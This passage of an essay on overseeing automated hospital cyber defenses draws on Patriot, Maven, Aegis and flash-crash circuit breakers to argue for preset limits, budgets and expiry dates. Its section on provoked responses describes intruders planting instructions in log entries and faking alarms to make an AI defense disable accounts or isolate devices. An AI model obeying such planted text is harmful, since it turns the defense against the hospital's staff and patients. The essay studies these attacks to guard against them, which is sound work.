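In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The board also judged Patriot's defense against real ballistic missiles a substantial success, and those attacks leave very little time for deliberation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot batteries, so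 even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. A hospital defense that checks thousands of logins a day has the same problem.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, a much larger system that combines military data and supports decisions about targets, raised the question again in 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign that began on February 28. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many people could review targets in parallel and may have prepared much of the list in advance.

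On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Klare reports over 170, mostly students. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, the US military thought it was striking a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base, probably because its intelligence was outdated.

Maven's role in the Minab strike is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. That newsletter's headline overstates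 the evidence, because the officials gave AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not taken a public position.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September 2026. GZERO Media pointed out that people tend to blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *Newsweek*.

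The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since that person may have approved a recommendation based on old data. In that case, requiring approval could have prevented the strike only if the person had newer information or enough time to look for it.

A school does not move, so someone could have checked the site days earlier. The number of targets and the pace of the campaign probably limited the review more than any need to act within minutes, and the military chose that pace. A hospital under attack has less control over the pace because the intruder sets it. But the hospital can check some facts beforehand, such as which rooms a ventilation controller serves and whether its map of the network is up to date.

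The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An automated check using recent images could have caught this mistake, but one that relied on the same outdated records would have repeated it.

### The debate over approving each action

Security practitioners argued openly in 2026 about whether a person should be "in the loop", approving every action, or "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene. Witts (2026) reports in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* that Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a conference in March that many defensive processes are too slow against an attack by AI agents if they require a person. Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, added that companies already rely least on controls that depend on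 human behavior. She also worried that people would be left with the boring task of checking off an AI system's actions.

PayPal, which uses AI defenses, already leaves people out of some responses when it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful, according to its security chief, Shaun Khalfan. That standard is hard to meet. A pattern that is right 99.9% of the time and triggers 10,000 times a year will still be wrong 10 times. PayPal may accept 10 mistaken account freezes, but a hospital might not accept even one locked account during an operation.

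ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues against having people approve each action because of automation bias. It says a strategy has already failed if it depends on an analyst catching a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log, and it recommends that people audit the rules and safeguards instead. Supervision has a similar weakness, though, because someone watching a console can also fail to notice what the software does not flag, as students with the aid did in the 1999 experiment.

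There is still a good case for keeping a person in some decisions. People may know things that nobody has entered into a system, for example that a surgeon is halfway through an operation. They can also refuse when an intruder is trying to provoke a harmful response, as with the repeated help desk calls that would freeze the hospital's payroll. And their approval makes it clearer who is responsible.

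An imperfect approver can be worth having. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 proposed plans are bad, the same share as for the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment. An approver who catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones would block 15 bad plans and about 49 good ones. Leaving aside the delay, the approver is worth having if carrying out a bad plan does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is probably true of shutting down a ward's ventilation, but not of quarantining a suspicious email.

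This supports the compromise in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report from an August security conference. Under that compromise, AI handles common tasks that are easy to reverse, but people still approve actions that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also warned there against replacing all entry-level staff with AI, because companies would lose the people who might develop into experienced leaders. A hospital that did this could eventually have nobody qualified to question a recommendation.

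The compromise classifies actions by how hard they are to undo. That matters, but so does how soon the attack does irreversible harm, because whether people can approve an action in time depends on it.

| | Irreversible harm is hours away | Irreversible harm is minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| Response is easy to undo | Software can act, or a person can approve | Software acts and a person reviews it afterward |
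| Response is disruptive or permanent | A person approves | A person may be too slow, and software may do serious damage |

A stolen payment often belongs in the left column, and switching an isolation room to local control belongs in the top right. The difficult cases are in the bottom right. If the only way to stop the intruder within 10 minutes is to cut a network that the operating rooms also use, waiting for both the duty manager and the chief surgeon to approve it could take too long. Letting the software decide would give it authority over a trade-off between patients. Tim Burke, a technology consultant quoted by Muncaster, advises organizations to decide in advance who may contain an attack. In these cases the hospital would also have to decide in advance what that person, or the software, may sacrifice.

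## Directing the system by limits set in advance

Managers, clinicians and engineers can make a hospital's hardest decisions before an attack, when they have weeks to debate them. They choose the goals and write advance limits, which are rules on what a defense may do without human approval. During an attack, the defenses act at machine speed within those limits, and people decide only the cases outside them.

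Unlike a playbook, a limit restricts any response the system produces, so the hospital can write one without knowing who might attack or how.

### Drexler on tactical and strategic decisions

In Section 27 of his report, Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. In tactical tasks such as guiding missiles or trading shares, a slow decision can lose the contest, so he expects people to give machines direct control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are less urgent, and their criteria may be ambiguous. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

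People can choose a strategy slowly and still respond quickly. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which provides for an immediate counterstrike even though officials have revised it over decades. Similarly, a hospital's board could spend a month deciding how much money to risk to keep the isolation rooms safe, and the building defense could apply that decision in five seconds.

Drexler adds that the software doesn't need to rank the options on a single scale. It can use Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. People then make the remaining trade-offs. This suits a board with a month to choose, but a defense operating at machine speed can't wait for people to decide, so they have to make the trade-offs beforehand.

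No person could supply a new strategy within seconds, so the argument depends on events that require one being rare. Drexler thinks they "seem likely to be rare", particularly if leaders have already made good use of strategic advice from AI. If such an event did occur, he suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice, or that a strategy approved earlier could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

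### Attackers who look for surprises

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker searches for gaps in an emergency plan. Suppose 1% of possible attacks fall outside the hospital's plans. An attacker who tried 300 independent variations on a simulated copy of the hospital would have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack the plans don't cover. If the hospital searched first and closed nine-tenths of the gaps, the attacker would need about 3,000 tries for the same chance.

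Whether surprises are rare therefore depends on who can search more. A society could give its defenders the resource advantage that Drexler proposes, but a single hospital couldn't. The hospital's suppliers, however, might run such searches for many customers.

The fallbacks are also weaker against an attacker. A person choosing from a menu in a hurry is prone to automation bias, and the software that wrote the menu has already made most of the decision by selecting the options. Giving the defense extra powers in an emergency is riskier still, because an attacker who can create an emergency can trigger them. If those powers let the defense take any action it classifies as necessary, the hospital has given it an open-ended goal that takes effect when it is most dangerous.

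Limits on harm work better than plans when something unexpected happens. Requiring a minimum pressure difference in the isolation rooms protects patients from a bad response by the defense, even if nobody foresaw the attack. But this limit can't guarantee that a good response exists, so an intruder could still win by finding an attack that the defense can stop only by breaking a limit.

### When a defense should act without asking

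A simple rule can decide whether a defense should act at once or wait for a person. It should act if

*p* × (loss from waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real. The loss from waiting is the harm a real attack does before a person answers, and the loss from a false alarm is the harm the response does when there is no attack. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the loss from waiting is 50 units of harm.

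| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of a false alarm | Act at once? | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze an account | 5 | 15 | 3.5 | Yes | Above 9% |
| Stop intensive-care ventilation | 400 | 15 | 280 | No | Above 89% |

The system estimates only *p*. The hospital's staff make the value judgments beforehand, rating how bad each outcome would be on a common measure of harm. Here they have judged stopping the ventilation to be 80 times as bad as freezing an account.

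The last column shows a flaw in applying the rule mechanically. If *p* reached 95%, the defense would stop the ventilation, although this would harm patients whether or not the attack was real. The rule counts the harm from the response only when the alarm is false. The hospital should therefore subtract the harm the response would do during a real attack from the loss it would prevent. For the ventilation, 50 minus 400 is negative, so no probability could justify stopping it. For the account, the corrected loss is 45, so the rule still easily allows the freeze.

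The loss from waiting also depends on how long the wait is. Suppose the 50 units build up at 10 a minute while the duty manager takes five minutes to answer. If the manager is already on the phone and can answer in 30 seconds, waiting loses only 5 units. That lowers the expected loss to 1.5, which is less than 3.5, so the defense should ask the manager. The hospital might therefore reasonably automate the freeze at three in the morning, when the manager may take longer to answer, and require approval at noon.

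The rule can also be misleading because it applies to each action separately. Freezing 200 accounts could do much more than 200 times the harm of freezing one if it left a ward with nobody who could open patient records. So the hospital also needs a limit on the total number of frozen accounts.

### Preset rules on Aegis warships

The US Navy has directed a fast defense this way for decades. Its ship-defense system, Aegis, uses a central computer to control a ship's radar and weapons. The crew write the computer's rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. *Army of None* describes four settings for the system.

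| Setting | Computer's role | Crew's role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects on radar | Direct each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit the target | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Take a final action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets preset conditions | Can stop the engagement |

A crew can combine the settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. They prepare the rules in stages:

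1. Months before a deployment, officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis draft rules for the expected missions and region. The captain approves them.
2. When the ship arrives, the crew test the rules against real radar traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. A hardware switch cuts the power needed to launch, so nothing can fire.
3. The captain activates the rules if a fight is likely. Only the captain can do so, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the authority in writing.
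4. With the rules active, an officer keeps a hand on the key that disables firing. The crew can also destroy a missile after launch.

In a demonstration for the book, the crew took less than a minute to fire manually. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds. Auto-Special is meant to handle more threats than 10 or 12 people on watch can follow. Captain Galluch, who ran the demonstration, was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, as long as they were tested and ready.

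The book contrasts this with the Patriot batteries of 2003. Patriot's designers had written its rules years earlier, and its operators could choose between only a few modes. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the first shootdown, whereas Galluch had 18 years' experience before taking command of an Aegis ship. On Aegis, the people who understood the rules and the local conditions also had the authority to activate those rules.

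Preset rules can also restrain people. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet while fighting gunboats. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and they shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. It was on a commercial route and broadcasting its identity, so a system following well-written rules should not have fired at it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) also suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented the mistake.

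*Army of None*, published in 2018, reported no similar incident in the three decades that followed. But in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet during a Houthi attack after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis afterward. Limits on when to fire offer little protection if the system or its crew misidentifies the target.

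A hospital would find parts of the Aegis method hard to copy. A captain can usually tell when a ship is entering dangerous waters, but a hospital may not know that an intruder is coming, so it would have to leave some rules active all the time. Hospital staff may also lack the practice that Aegis crews get. John Hawley, who led the Army's review of Patriot after the shootdowns, attributed the Navy's better record partly to crews who use Aegis every day and get constant feedback. Staff who have never seen a coordinated attack would depend on rehearsals, and Hawley warned that easy rehearsals can make people overestimate their skill.

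### The five-second pause in the flash crash

Financial markets use a simpler kind of advance limit. On May 6, 2010, prices in US markets collapsed within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the exchange CME paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilized.

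The rule was meant to interrupt a known kind of cascade. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the pause lets new orders arrive so that the exchange can match them with the waiting stop-loss orders. Nobody had to recognize the crash or approve the pause, because people had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand.

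The five-second pause probably helped, although prices might have recovered anyway. FIA notes that far fewer orders were waiting to trade afterward than before, so the market hadn't returned to normal. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. Trading software can place orders within five seconds, but people need longer to understand an event.

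The pause also covered only one exchange's contracts and did not extend to other markets. CME Group (2010) called for uniform standards for canceling mistaken trades and an end to placeholder quotes that let valuable shares sell for a penny. Regulators later approved limits for individual shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes bands that block trades more than 5% away from recent prices for the largest companies' shares and 10% for most others.

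Regulators also revised the halts that apply across the stock, options and futures markets. According to JD Supra's summary of the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%. One trigger therefore produces the same holding action in every market. A hospital could similarly use one trigger to hold large payments, block new logins and switch the isolation rooms to local control. But it would need a different holding action for each domain, because it can't pause a patient's breathing while people decide what to do.

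Even a brief halt can do harm if it is a false alarm. A critic quoted by IFLR called most of the market-wide trading halts in March 2020 "totally unnecessary". Investors had already had all night to consider the news, so a halt just after the opening gave them little benefit. Before a hospital writes a pause into its rules, it should likewise ask what people or systems could do with the extra time.

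### Writing limits for several domains

Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026), a November blog post, applies the idea to AI defense across user accounts, devices, email and cloud services. Its design, which is conceptual and not an official Microsoft framework, has separate stages for reading data, reasoning, deciding and acting. AI agents investigate and recommend, but fixed rules outside the language model score the risk. The system can then take only listed actions suited to that risk, and a person must approve the consequential ones.

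This resembles the approval code in Orange's 5G system, but it covers more domains. The post also warns that missing account logs or outdated records of who owns a machine can lead an agent to give "a precise answer to the wrong question". It recommends starting with simulated data and measuring unsafe actions as well as security benefits.

A hospital using such a design might set limits like these, with invented figures:

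| Limit | Accounts | Payments | Isolation rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Freeze an account | Hold a transfer | Switch to local control |
| Budget | 10 accounts an hour | $2 million held at once | Six rooms |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| How to reverse it | Unfreeze the account | Release the transfer | Return to central control |
| Default if no rule applies | Leave open and call the duty manager | Hold and call the finance director | Keep the last safe settings and call an engineer |

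A list of permitted actions is more useful if it also restricts where the system may use them. As Work explains, US autonomous weapons have been able to attack only specific classes of target, within a set area and time. The Pentagon developed and tested a weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. Leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong target would grow with the area and duration of the search.

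A budget limits the damage a mistake can do before anyone corrects it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that this damage depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. If a faulty defense froze an account every two seconds and staff needed five minutes to stop it, it would freeze 150 accounts. The budget in the table would limit that to 10.

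Permissions need expiry dates, just as actions do. A freeze might end after 30 minutes, while the permission to freeze accounts might end after six months unless the staff renew it. If the permission never expired, a defense could keep following rules written for equipment that the hospital has since replaced.

An action can have irreversible effects even if the command behind it can be reversed. An engineer can restore the airflow in a room within seconds, but this won't undo an infection that a patient caught in the meantime. The hospital should therefore count an action as reversible only while its effects can still be undone.

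The safe default also has to differ between domains. Under US weapons policy, as Work quotes it, a system that can't finish within the intended time should stop or ask its operator. Stopping is usually safe for a missile that hasn't yet attacked, but it isn't safe for ventilation, so the default there is to keep running.

None of these limits requires a person to approve each action. Horowitz (2025), in the War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy on autonomous weapons has no such requirement either, although officials often say it does. Horowitz suggests dropping talk of people being in or out of "the loop" and emphasizing the judgment they exercise when they authorize force beforehand. This emphasis makes responsibility clearer only if the people who authorize a system can predict what it will do.

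### Provoked responses

An attacker who knows the limits can try to make the defense harm its owner. Scharre lists manipulation by an enemy among the ways autonomous weapons could turn on their own side. An intruder could do this to an AI defense by planting instructions. The Microsoft post warns that text hidden in a log entry must never lead the system to isolate a device or disable an account. Keeping such decisions outside the language model helps, but an intruder can still fake the evidence that the fixed rules use.

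The act-or-wait rule is vulnerable because it doesn't account for false alarms that an intruder causes on purpose. In the earlier example, 3 alarms in 10 were real, so freezing an account was worthwhile. Suppose an intruder adds 40 fake alarms for every 10 ordinary ones. Now only 3 in 50 are real, and that 6% is below the 9% needed to justify a freeze. The intruder benefits either way, because the defense will either keep freezing legitimate users' accounts or update *p* and stop responding to alarms, including real ones.

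A budget doesn't fully solve this problem. With a limit of 10 freezes an hour, an intruder could trigger 10 false freezes and then use an eleventh account freely until a person responded. The hospital could reserve part of the budget for the accounts that can do the most harm, and could alert the duty manager when half of it is gone. It could also require evidence from two sources that would be hard for an intruder to fake together, such as a login record and a callback to the employee. But the callback would bring back some of the delay that the limits were meant to avoid.

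### Rules that conflict

Rules that make sense within their own domains can conflict when an attack crosses between them. In a hospital, a fire rule might unlock every door while a security rule locks the pharmacy. An intruder could set off a fire alarm to reach the drugs. Ranking the fire rule first would protect lives but leave the pharmacy open, so the hospital might write a narrower rule that unlocks the pharmacy only from the inside.

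Finding such conflicts takes more work as the number of rules grows. Forty rules make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Aegis crews test how their rules overlap before relying on them, and software could check most combinations of a hospital's rules in simulation. The staff would still have to decide what should happen in each conflict.

Even limits that don't contradict one another can allow too much harm in total. If each of five defenses may do up to 50 units of harm an hour, together they may do 250, possibly all to the same ward. A shared budget would prevent this. Some component would have to track the budget across domains, but counting and refusing requests is a bounded task.

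### How limits loosen

The hospital will want to change its limits after an attack. Suppose a response has a false-alarm cost of 40, and staff estimate the loss from waiting at 50. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 15 and the expected cost of a false alarm is 28, so the response is not automatic. An intruder then does serious damage while the defense waits for approval. If the shaken staff double their estimate of the loss from waiting to 100, the expected loss rises to 30 and the response becomes automatic. The change may be justified, but if every crisis permanently loosens the limits, a series of reasonable decisions could leave the system with authority that nobody would have granted all at once.

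The historical evidence for this pattern is mixed. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended more human control. After the flash crash, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, made market-wide halts easier to trigger by replacing thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% with the current, lower ones in 2013. That constrained traders more, but it also allowed an automatic system to intervene sooner. People seem to respond to the kind of error they have just seen, so a crisis caused by waiting is more likely to loosen the limits than one caused by acting.

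Competition can lead companies to loosen limits even without a crisis. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that the AI developer Anthropic had softened a commitment to pause work on potentially dangerous models, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. A hospital supplier might similarly relax its default limits if rival products responded faster.

The hospital could make emergency changes expire after 30 days unless someone outside the security team renewed them. It could also replay past false alarms under the proposed limits, so staff would see the harm from acting as clearly as the harm from waiting.

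In November 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed about how much authority people should give up to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having favored turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both spoken against handing society over to AI.

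According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, while Axios stood by its report. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), describes Amodei's distinction between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car.

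Limits set in advance depend on a similar distinction, between completing a task and deciding what matters. A defense that freezes an account under the hospital's rules is completing a task, but if it could change the 400 units assigned to stopping intensive-care ventilation, it would be deciding how much the patients' safety matters.
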